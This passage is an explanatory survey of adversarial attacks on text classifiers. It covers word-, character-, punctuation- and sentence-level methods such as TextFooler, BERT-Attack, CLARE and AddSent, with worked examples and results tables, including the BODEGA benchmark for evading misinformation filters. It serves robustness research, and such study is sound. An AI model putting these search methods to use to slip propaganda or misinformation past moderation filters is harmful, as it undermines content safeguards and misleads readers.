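# Word-level and sentence-level adversarial attacks on language models, and how they extend to longer texts

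## What an adversarial text attack is and how it is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. It might label a film review as positive or negative, a news item as sport or business, or a post as containing propaganda or not. Most current classifiers are language models, which are neural networks that have learned statistical patterns from large collections of text. An adversarial text attack alters an input to such a model so that the model changes its label but a person would still give the original one. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the model under attack the victim model, or victim.

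*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. A sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rates it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaces "Perfect".

People study such failures partly to find out what a model learned in training, and partly because some writers have a motive to cause them. If a content filter rejects a post, its writer can reword it until it gets through. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA for this situation. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies the same methods to another use of language models, reviewing scientific papers.

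### Why text differs from images

The idea came from image recognition, where an attacker can hide the change completely. An image is a grid of numbers, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shift every one of them by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image x, J is the model's error given its weights θ and the correct label y, and the gradient ∇ₓJ shows how that error responds to a small change in each pixel. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, the classifier labels a panda as a "gibbon" after a change that leaves it looking like a panda to people. The change uses an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

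Such small shifts are enough because they add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, then moving each input by ε in the right direction moves the sum by εmn. A photograph can have hundreds of thousands of inputs.

None of this carries over directly to text. A word cannot change by 0.007; it can only stay the same or become another word. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that in text "all changes are perceptible". An attacker with access to the model's internals can shift the vectors that represent words, but the shifted point usually matches no real word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) warn in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that rounding it to the nearest word may produce something irrelevant. They instead measure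 the size of a change by edit distance, the minimum number of edits needed to turn one text into the other.

An attacker on a 20-word review therefore has 20 places to work with, not hundreds of thousands. More words give more places. Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97% of film reviews, which they had cut to 100 words, but on only 70% of the sentences in a logical inference task, which average 9 words, and they blame the shortness. (The two tasks also used different models and different goals, so the comparison is loose.)

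### The definition

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the much-copied attack TextFooler, state the requirement as two conditions. Let F be the victim, x the original text and x′ the altered one. Then x′ is a valid adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

where Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is now the lowest similarity that the attacker accepts. In practice there is a further condition: the victim must have labelled x correctly to begin with, since otherwise the "attack" might only correct a mistake.

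Most of the difficulty is in defining Sim. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) breaks it into yes-or-no constraints in four groups, illustrated with the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" violates the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" violates the one on grammar. Inserting stray symbols and digits into the words violates the constraint on character overlap. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps both meaning and grammar, but a reader would suspect that someone had tampered with the text.

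Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. For example, someone who circulates a pirated document may not care whether readers notice the edits. An edit that preserves the meaning of a text can still change its correct label. If the task is to distinguish Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label.

The first condition varies too. In an untargeted attack any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The two are the same when there are only two labels, although BODEGA uses "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks on non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged. Outside classification, the goal can be quite specific. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an English-to-German translator that handles "100°F" correctly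 but renders "102°F" as "22°C".

An attack is a constrained search defined by a goal, a set of constraints, a set of permitted edits, and a method for choosing which edits to try. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds a budget to this definition, a fixed limit on how many inputs the attacker may send to the victim. Each input sent during an attack is called a query.

### What the attacker can see

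Attacks differ first in how much access the attacker has to the victim model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, so a single backward pass can estimate how much each word affects the model's prediction.

A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. If the outputs include the victim model's probability for each label, the attack is score-based (many papers say "soft-label"). The attacker can then delete a word and, if the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, infer that the word affects the prediction. In a label-only attack ("hard-label" or "decision-based"), the victim returns only its final answer, and most single edits don't change it. Guo and colleagues consider this the realistic case because most commercial interfaces do not return confidence scores.

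BODEGA's setting falls in between. Przybyła and colleagues give the attacker the score, a general description of the victim's architecture, and its training data, which the attacker could use to train a surrogate model to practise on. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, explains that it requires the score on purpose, because a platform testing its own filter has the score even though an outsider normally does not.

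### What the attacker can change

Edits also vary in size. At the character level, Gao and colleagues turn "heart" into "herat". A reader easily corrects the typo, but a model with a fixed dictionary treats the word as unknown. At the word level, the usual edit replaces a word with a synonym, though an attacker can also delete, insert or reorder words. At the phrase level, several words change together. Przybyła and colleagues give the example of "rise of" becoming "surge in", which independent synonym swaps would not reliably produce.

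Sentence-level attacks include two different operations, paraphrasing and inserting distracting content. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) lists them together, as most taxonomies do. Paraphrasing replaces the author's words, while insertion leaves them all in place and adds a sentence meant to draw the model's attention elsewhere. Taxonomies generally stop at the sentence level, but for longer texts it helps to add a passage level, at which the attacker rewrites or adds several sentences at once.

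Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2020. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages that question-answering systems read, other groups inserted and removed important words, and HotFlip used gradients to choose character and word changes. In January 2018 Gao and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells important words under black-box access. Later that year Alzantot and colleagues searched for synonym replacements with a genetic algorithm, which combines the best altered texts in a population to produce better ones, while Mohit Iyyer, Marco Ribeiro and their co-authors worked on paraphrases. TextFooler followed in 2019. In 2020 BERT-Attack and BAE began to take replacements from a language model, which can take the surrounding words into account. The same year, the *TextAttack* library reimplemented 16 attacks in one framework, many of which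 shared most of their parts.

### The measures

Four numbers describe how an attack performed. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs for which the attack changes the victim's answer. The modification rate is the share of words changed in a successful attack. The query count is the number of inputs sent to the victim. The semantic similarity score is a model's estimate of how close the original and modified texts are in meaning.

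In an invented example, an attacker targets the ten-word review "The plot drags but the lead actor is truly wonderful." The attacker first uses one query to find that the victim model classifies the review as positive with probability 0.90. Deleting each word in turn takes ten more queries and shows that "wonderful" affects the prediction most, followed by "truly". The attacker then tries four synonyms for "wonderful", using one query each. None changes the label, but "marvellous" lowers the probability to 0.58, so the attacker keeps it. The attacker next tries three synonyms for "truly", again using one query each, and "genuinely" lowers the probability to 0.47, which changes the label to negative.

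- **Query count:** 1 + 10 + 4 + 3 = 18.
- **Modification rate:** 2 of 10 words, or 20%.
- **Attack success rate:** 1 of 1, or 100%, for this review alone.

A success rate is useful only when it is measured over a whole test set. Suppose the victim model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and the attack changes its answer on 63 of those 90. The usual practice, which *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) follows, is to exclude inputs that the model already got wrong, so the success rate is 63/90, or 70%. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, which here is 27% because 27 of the 100 reviews are still labeled correctly.

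A model computes the similarity score. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to convert each text into a vector, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction. BODEGA uses BLEURT, a model built to compare generated sentences with reference sentences. Because BLEURT handles one sentence at a time, Przybyła and colleagues pair up the sentences of the two texts and average the scores. In a 30-sentence article, one sentence that has lost its meaning barely lowers that average. Even on short texts, it is disputable how well any of these scores matches human judgement.

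BODEGA also combines its measures into one. For each text it multiplies three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. An attack that changes the answer on half of its texts, each with a semantic score of 0.8 and a character score of 0.9, gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The combined score needs no threshold for "similar enough", but a middling score may come from many successes that change the text a lot or a few that change it little, so the components are worth reading separately.

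The other measures can also mislead. A success rate depends on how strict the constraints were. TextFooler's published rate was higher than the genetic algorithm's, but when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under identical constraints, the genetic algorithm found more adversarial examples. A lower modification rate can mean more edits if the text is longer. Against BERT, a 2018 language model that is still the standard target, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in the shortest reviews, or about three words, and 6.1% in the longest, or about thirteen.

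Whether an attack is practical depends on how many queries it needs, and longer texts require more. Przybyła and colleagues allow 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day.

### The test sets and their lengths

A few test sets recur throughout this research. The lengths of the first four below come from Jin and colleagues, and those of the four misinformation tasks come from Przybyła and colleagues.

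| Test set | One text consists of | Labels | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | a sentence from a film review | positive, negative | 20 |
| AG News | a news headline and description | four topics | 43 |
| Yelp | a customer review | positive, negative | 152 |
| IMDB | a full film review | positive, negative | 215 |
| Propaganda recognition | a sentence from a news article | propaganda, none | 24 |
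| Fact-checking | a claim with evidence from Wikipedia | supported, refuted | 41 |
| Rumour detection | a Twitter post with its replies | rumour, not a rumour | 320 |
| Hyperpartisan news | a news article | hyperpartisan, not | 709 |

In the misinformation tasks, the attacker may edit any part of the text, including the evidence in fact-checking and other people's replies in a rumour thread. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by arguing that users write all of that material and an attacker could influence it to some degree.

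The word "long" means little in this literature without a word count. Guo and colleagues, like many others in the field, call Yelp and IMDB "long-text datasets", though Yelp reviews average 152 words, about one paragraph, and IMDB reviews average 215, or one to a few paragraphs. The average hyperpartisan article is more than three times as long as the average IMDB review. Jin and colleagues included a set of fake-news articles averaging 885 words, and BERT's accuracy after the attack was highest on that set, at 19.3%. Length may not be the reason, since BERT's accuracy before the attack was also higher there, at 97.8%, than on any of the other four classification sets.

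Reported text lengths can overstate how much text the victim model reads. Alzantot and colleagues report an average of 229 words for IMDB reviews but ran their experiments on 100-word versions. One of BODEGA's victim models accepts at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it never reads the end of a 709-word article, and edits there cannot change its answer.

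## Deleting, replacing and inserting single words

Most word-level attacks have two stages. The attacker first ranks the words by estimating how much the victim model's output depends on each one, then edits them from most to least important until the answer changes. TextFooler is the standard example, and later attacks mostly keep its structure and replace one part.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler is a score-based attack. It first sends the victim the original text X, whose correct label is Y, and records F_Y(X), the victim's probability for Y. It then deletes one word, records the new probability, puts the word back and moves on to the next. As long as the victim still answers Y without the word w, the importance of w is the fall in that probability:

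I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

Here X∖w is the text without w. If deleting w changes the answer to another label Z, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two labels, the extra term cannot change how the words are ranked. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the term doubles the fall, and a deletion that changes the answer always causes a larger fall than one that doesn't. With three or more labels, the term can move a word up the ranking.

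TextFooler sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar. It then takes the remaining words in order and does the following for each:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These particular vectors were built for finding synonyms.
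2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those whose semantic similarity score falls below a threshold.
4. It sends the surviving texts to the victim. If any of them changes the answer, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers F_Y the most, if any does, and goes on to the next word.

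This is a greedy search, since TextFooler never goes back to a word it has replaced. Jin and colleagues describe the third step as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each new text with the version altered so far. If the pseudocode is right, small losses of meaning can add up over many replacements even though each one passes the check.

### A worked example

The headline and all the scores in this example are invented. A classifier sorts news into four topics, and gives "Striker sues club over unpaid bonus" a probability of 0.70 for sport and 0.20 for business. Deleting each word in turn gives these results:

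| Deleted word | Sport | Business | Answer | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striker | 0.40 | 0.52 | business | 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 |
| sues | 0.75 | 0.12 | sport | −0.05 |
| club | 0.36 | 0.34 | sport | 0.34 |
| over | 0.70 | 0.20 | sport | 0.00 |
| unpaid | 0.73 | 0.16 | sport | −0.03 |
| bonus | 0.78 | 0.10 | sport | −0.08 |

Deleting "club" lowers the sport score slightly more than deleting "Striker" does, but only deleting "Striker" changes the classifier's answer, so the extra term ranks "Striker" first. Deleting "bonus" raises the sport score, so that word ranks last.

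For "Striker", the candidates from the word vectors are "forward", "attacker" and "picketer". "Picketer" comes from the other sense of "striker", because a word has the same vector in every context. The similarity check removes it before TextFooler queries the model. "Forward" lowers the sport score to 0.66 and "attacker" lowers it to 0.55. Sport is still the top class in both cases, so TextFooler keeps "attacker", which lowers the score more. For "club", it tries "team", which has little effect, and then "association" and "organisation", which both change the answer to business. "Organisation" lowers the sport score further, but TextFooler keeps "association" because it has the higher similarity score.

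The result is "Attacker sues association over unpaid bonus", with two of six words changed after 1 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 12 queries. It counts as a success, although a reader who saw only the new headline might label it business too, and only human judges can determine whether readers would.

### What TextFooler achieved

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each test set. These are the results against BERT:

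| Test set | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Modification rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (logical inference) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

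Older models did worse still. A convolutional network went from 89.2% accuracy on IMDB to zero, with 3.5% of the words changed.

The fake-news articles needed the most changes, about 104 words each. Jin and colleagues attributed the high accuracy that remained after the attack to a difference between the labels. They found it easy to make the victim model classify a real article as fake, but much harder to make it classify a fake article as real.

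They also tested whether the ranking matters by replacing words in random order, with the modification rate held fixed. With random order, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% instead of 11.5% on MR, and 80.8% instead of 12.5% on AG News.

### Other ways to score words

Instead of deleting a word, an attacker can replace it with "unknown", the victim's entry for any word outside its dictionary, as Gao and colleagues do in DeepWordBug. They also tried scores based on parts of the text. A word's "head score" is the victim's score for the text up to and including that word, minus its score for the text before it. The "tail score" is the victim's score for the text from that word onward, minus its score for the text after it. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the tail score of "favorite" is the score for "favorite restaurant" minus the score for "restaurant".

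The best score depended on the model being attacked. Each attack could make up to 30 character edits per text, and the results are averages over eight test sets. Against a recurrent network that reads words one after another, the tail score cut accuracy by 68% of its original value, the "unknown" score by 63%, the head score by 44%, and random choice by 7%. Against a convolutional network that reads characters, the "unknown" score did best at 49%, and the head score, at 11%, did no better than random choice.

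A limit of thirty edits is generous. The average AG News item in this experiment has about 41 words, so DeepWordBug could misspell nearly three quarters of them when attacking the word-reading model. It works down the ranking until it reaches the limit, even if the answer changes sooner, so it needs no queries after the ranking.

Scores of this kind measure what happens when a word disappears, but the attacker is going to replace the word, which may have a quite different effect. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore tried out the replacements before ranking the words. Their attack, PWWS, finds for each word the synonym that lowers the victim's probability most, and calls that fall ΔP\*. It also computes the word's saliency S, the fall when "unknown" replaces the word. The ranking uses the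 product:

H(w) = softmax(S)_w × ΔP\*(w)

The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1. Saliencies within one text can differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. The order therefore usually depends mostly on the effect of the actual synonym.

Ren and colleagues compared several orders for replacing words, using the same candidate replacements each time. Against a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, replacing words in reading order changed 15.1% of the words and reduced accuracy to 10.0%. Ranking words by saliency alone was barely better, changing 14.4% of the words and reducing accuracy to 9.6%. PWWS changed only 3.8% and reduced accuracy to 5.5%. Its advantage was much smaller on news topic classification, where it changed 16.8% of the words, against 20.2% for saliency alone, and left accuracy at 56.7%.

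Ranking words well mainly saves edits, and it decides whether an attack succeeds when edits are limited. Saliency hardly beat reading order in Ren and colleagues' experiment because the attack could continue until the answer changed or the words ran out. Random order made TextFooler far less effective because Jin and colleagues capped the number of edits, so each badly chosen word used up part of the allowance. A third comparison, in *BERT-ATTACK* by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), falls between these two. It tested attacks on BERT using MultiNLI, another logical inference task. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 7.9% with the most important words first, 20.2% in random order, and 27.2% with the least important first, while the modification rate rose from 8.8% to 12.2% and 15.0%.

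*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, an attack that also ranks positions by the effect of the actual edit. When limited to replacements, CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of AG News items, against 63.4% for BERT-Attack, which ranks words before choosing their replacements. The researchers attribute the difference to the ranking, though the two attacks also take their candidates from different language models.

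Deletion scores also work on models that write text instead of choosing a label. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one word of a prompt at a time and measures how much the average log-probability of the model's original response changes, per token. It ignores the sign of the change, because a word matters to the response whether its removal makes that response more likely or less. TextFooler keeps the sign, since it needs to push the score in one direction. (All of these methods need scores of some kind, and label-only attacks have to rank words differently or not at all.)

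### Where the replacements come from

TextFooler's word vectors don't account for context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where the vectors may suggest replacing "poor" with "broke".

PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by meaning, but it replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with a different name of the same type. It chooses the most frequent name that never occurs in training texts with the input's correct label. Ren and colleagues describe this as a slight change in meaning. That may be fair when the task is to sort film reviews, but in fact-checking a different name makes a different claim. Choosing names this way also requires labelled training data, which TextFooler does not need.

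Masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, can produce candidate words that fit the sentence. BAE masks a word, takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers, and removes those with the wrong part of speech or a similarity score below 0.8. In "the food was good", BERT's fillers for "good" may well include "bad", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning, so the attack relies on the filter to remove such words.

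BERT-Attack masks words only to rank them. When it looks for candidates, it leaves the original word in place and takes BERT's top predictions for that position. Linyang Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat", where "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were masked. Leaving the words visible also means that one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of pieces and keeps the most fluent. In sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Li and colleagues concede that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words.

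BERT-Attack needed fewer edits and fewer queries than TextFooler. On Yelp, it changed 4.1% of the words and used 273 queries, while TextFooler changed 12.8% and used 743. The difference was largest on the fake-news articles, where BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 15.5% by changing 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article. In one film review, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" was enough to make the attacked model classify the review as negative.

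### Inserting words

Inserting a word, like adding a sentence, leaves the author's words in place. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) combined insertions with changes and removals. In one case, adding a made-up fact changed the classifier's label from a confident "means of transportation" to "film". According to Ren and colleagues, the method required a lot of human work, such as looking up related facts to insert.

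BAE automates insertion with the same masked language model. It ranks words by deletion, places a mask to the left or right of an important word, and tries BERT's suggestions for the gap. The authors compared four modes: replacing only, inserting only, doing either one at each position, and doing both. These are BERT's accuracies after each attack:

| Test set | Before | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Either | Both |
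|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |

Replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler here. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that this is because the attacked classifier and the model that proposes replacements both started from the same BERT, so swapping words that BERT treats as interchangeable hardly affects the classifier. Allowing insertions made up for this weakness. On MR, 24.3% of the test sentences were successfully attacked in the "either" mode but not by replacement alone.

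Insertions also had the highest similarity scores of the four modes, as expected, since they keep all the original words in order. The output can still read oddly. "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which the victim model classified as negative even though two of the added words, "lovely" and "pleasant", are positive.

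CLARE can insert a word anywhere, whereas BAE inserts words only next to those it has ranked as important. At each position, CLARE considers three edits: replacing the word, inserting one after it, and merging it with the next word into a single word. Merging can amount to a deletion, as when "New York" becomes "York". For each edit, a masked language model supplies words that are likely enough in context and keep the text similar enough to the original, and CLARE picks the one that lowers the victim's score most. It keeps only the best of the three edits at each position, so it never changes the same position twice, and applies the edits in order of their effect.

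CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of AG News items, changing 6.1% of the words. It succeeded on 68.1% using only insertions, 66.7% using only replacements, and 47.2% using only merges. The test texts were at most 100 words long. Removing the requirement that a word be likely in context raised the success rate to 95.7% but nearly doubled the perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. An attack's success rate therefore depends in large part on how bad the writing is allowed to get.

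Inserting a word can change a sentence's meaning even when all the original words stay. In one of CLARE's examples, a character tries out a spell "but nothing happened". CLARE inserts "unexpected" to make "nothing unexpected happened", and the victim model's output changes. CLARE counts this as a success, although the new sentence means that something expected may have happened.

### Replacing several words at once

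All these attacks score and edit one place at a time, though neighbouring words often have a joint effect. *ValCAT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats spans of one to three consecutive words as units. It replaces each span in turn with an unknown token and scores the result with the same formula as TextFooler, including the extra term. It then uses T5, a language model that can fill one gap with several words, to generate replacements or insertions. A replacement can be at most two words longer than the original. After editing a span, ValCAT skips every other span that overlaps it.

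On Yelp, ValCAT succeeded on 93.1% of reviews, against 79.5% for BERT-Attack. It kept most of this gain when Deng and colleagues allowed it to replace only single words, though still with phrases of varying length, reaching 87.9% with 340 queries. Adding two- and three-word targets raised success to 90.8%, and adding insertions raised it to 93.1%, with 673 queries. Restricting ValCAT to three-word targets gave the most fluent text but only 80.7% success, probably because large edits use up the permitted modification rate quickly.

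Longer replacements can also change the meaning more. In one of the paper's examples, air that "tasted like molten metal" becomes air that "tasted nothing like air".

Published success rates for the same attack on the same test set can differ widely. The accuracies in BERT-Attack's own paper imply a success rate of 89% against BERT on AG News. Dianqi Li and colleagues report 63% for the same attack, and Deng and colleagues report 50%, slightly below their figure for TextFooler. The three BERT models were about equally accurate before the attack, so the differences probably come from the constraints placed on it.

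### A single punctuation mark

The smallest insertion changes no words at all. Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Punctuation-level Attack*, insert, move, delete or replace one punctuation mark. They ran each attack in two ways. An exhaustive search tries every possible version of the text. The alternative makes a single attempt, chosen by a model that predicts which version will succeed, with the help of a surrogate model trained on the victim's answers. The results for insertion were:

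| Task | Victim | Versions per text | Exhaustive search | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence well formed?) | ELECTRA | 363 | 90.8% | 67.4% |
| CoLA | XLM-R | 363 | 93.7% | 28.8% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | DistilBERT | 958 | 47.2% | 14.7% |
| WANLI (logical inference) | RoBERTa | 1,161 | 66.7% | 8.4% |
| WANLI | DeBERTa | 1,161 | 80.1% | 15.3% |

The CoLA figures are striking but the least convincing, because the task is to judge whether a sentence is well formed, and a misplaced comma can make it badly formed. One of the paper's examples begins "Most people probably, consider", and a victim model that rejects this sentence is arguably right. The other tasks provide better evidence. For example, a stray comma rarely changes whether two questions mean the same thing. On these tasks, one punctuation mark was enough to fool the model on roughly half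 to four fifths of the texts, but only after about a thousand tries, and a single attempt usually failed.

Wang and colleagues argue that inserting a mark is powerful because it shifts the position of every later token, while replacing a word affects only one. But any insertion shifts the later tokens, including inserting a word. The number of options seems to matter more. Deleting a mark succeeded on only 6 to 9% of texts, and there were on average one to three marks to delete.

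### Deletion as an attack

Few attacks delete words outright, even when removing a word lowers the victim's score. A word can have dozens of possible replacements but can only be deleted in one way, and the remaining sentence is often ungrammatical. More fundamentally, the deletions most likely to change the victim's answer are also the most likely to remove the text's meaning. Without "wonderful", a review may no longer express an opinion, so a victim that changes its answer has not made a mistake. These problems don't matter when deletion is only used to measure a word's effect on the score, because nobody reads the intermediate texts.

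Deletion is more revealing when it starts with the least important words. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called input reduction, which removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this while the victim model's answer stays the same. The result is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the model keeps its answer even when the remaining words no longer support one.

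They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, logical inference, and answering questions about an image. In each they shortened only one part of the input, such as the question. To get the shortest results, they kept several partly reduced versions at each step instead of one. (They also estimated importance from gradients to save time, which requires white-box access, but report that deleting each word in turn selects the same words.)

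After reduction, the passage questions had an average of 2.3 words left, the inference sentences 1.5, and the image questions 2.3. When a question about what Tesla had spent Astor's money on was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse with the reduced inputs, and their score on the passage questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7. When Feng and colleagues asked them to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they were split almost evenly.

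The paper attributes this behavior to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for answering complete questions confidently, but never shows it fragments that should leave it unsure. After further training to make the models uncertain about reduced inputs, the passage questions could be shortened only to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions did not suffer.

Longer texts also contain many words that a model can do without. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found that a BERT-based automated essay scorer kept 95% of its performance when the least important quarter of the words in each essay were deleted. The effect depends heavily on which words are deleted. In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (2023), a model that recognises paraphrases lost 2.5% of its performance when the least important third of the tokens were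 deleted, and 15.1% when a random third were.

### Where one-word-at-a-time ranking fails

The importance of a word depends on which other words are present. Feng and colleagues tracked importance scores while removing words from a question about a company that won a free advertisement. At the second step, "advertisement" was the most important word, but it became the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. TextFooler, PWWS and CLARE rank words only once, on the original text, so the scores may no longer apply after the first few edits. Recalculating them after every edit would help, but each recalculation requires another query for every remaining word.

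Redundancy causes a different error. In another invented example, a long review calls a film "wonderful" in its first paragraph and "superb" in its last, and the victim model scores it 0.95 positive. Removing just one of these words lowers the score to 0.94, because the other is still there, but removing both lowers it by 0.55, to 0.40. The ranking therefore gives each word an importance of only 0.01, no more than it might give an irrelevant detail such as the cinema's name.

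This blind spot also appears in time-series forecasting. *TempShap* (2026) planted duplicate information in the data and found that removing one item at a time gave that information only about half the credit it should have received. The error disappeared when the planted items were only weakly correlated.

Long texts tend to repeat themselves, so the problem should grow with length. Some evidence for this comes from the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed single steps from such reasoning and found that at most 8.9% of them were necessary on their own. For three of the four models, the share was lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, where the reasoning is longer and each step contributes less. These tests removed whole steps rather than words, and because they removed one step at a time, they do not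 show that a model could do without 90% of the steps at once.

A word's importance can also be hard to detect when the victim model is very confident. Many classifiers add up evidence and then convert the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a word contributes one unit of evidence on the logistic scale. If the probability is 0.90, deleting the word lowers it to 0.77. If a long and emphatic review has brought the probability to 0.999, deleting the same word lowers it only to 0.997. An attacker who sees enough decimals can still rank the words, but an interface that rounds to two would show 1.00 both times. BERT-Attack avoids this by using the victim's raw scores from before the conversion, where those are available.

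Long texts are still vulnerable. BERT-Attack needed only about ten changes in an 885-word article, and Linyang Li and colleagues conclude from their results on reviews that the attacked model often relies on a few words even when the text is long. Deleting one word at a time will find those words, but it won't work when the evidence is spread across many words. ValCAT's spans help then only if the words that belong together are next to each other. Deleting words in pairs would find a "wonderful" and a "superb" at opposite ends of a review, but a 215-word review has 23,005 pairs to test.

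## Adding whole sentences to a passage or document

Adding a sentence leaves the original words unchanged, and unlike TextFooler's search, the search for a successful attack doesn't have to grow with the text. An attacker who adds one sentence at the end can try a few candidate sentences in that one position, whether the text has 50 words or 5,000.

The added sentence must not change the correct answer, which is harder to guarantee for some tasks than for others. Adding a sentence of praise to a film review arguably makes the review more favourable. The correct answer is easier to preserve when the task is to answer questions about a passage. If a passage names the city that Tesla moved to in 1880, adding a sentence about where someone else moved in 1881 does not change the answer to a question about Tesla's move.

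### Distractors for question-answering systems

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) adds sentences to paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a run of words from the paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and a system correctly names him as the quarterback who was 38 in that game. After Jia and Liang add "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answers "Jeff Dean".

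Synonym attacks exploit the opposite weakness, oversensitivity. A classifier that changes its label when "spotless" replaces "perfect" is reacting to a change that doesn't matter. Jia and Liang call a system that answers "Jeff Dean" overly stable, because it treats two sentences about different things as equivalent on the basis of shared words.

Their main method, AddSent, builds a distractor in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

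1. AddSent alters the question, so that a sentence answering the new question cannot answer the old one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with nearby words from a set of word vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang prepared one for each of 26 types, and the one for this type is "Central Park".
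3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

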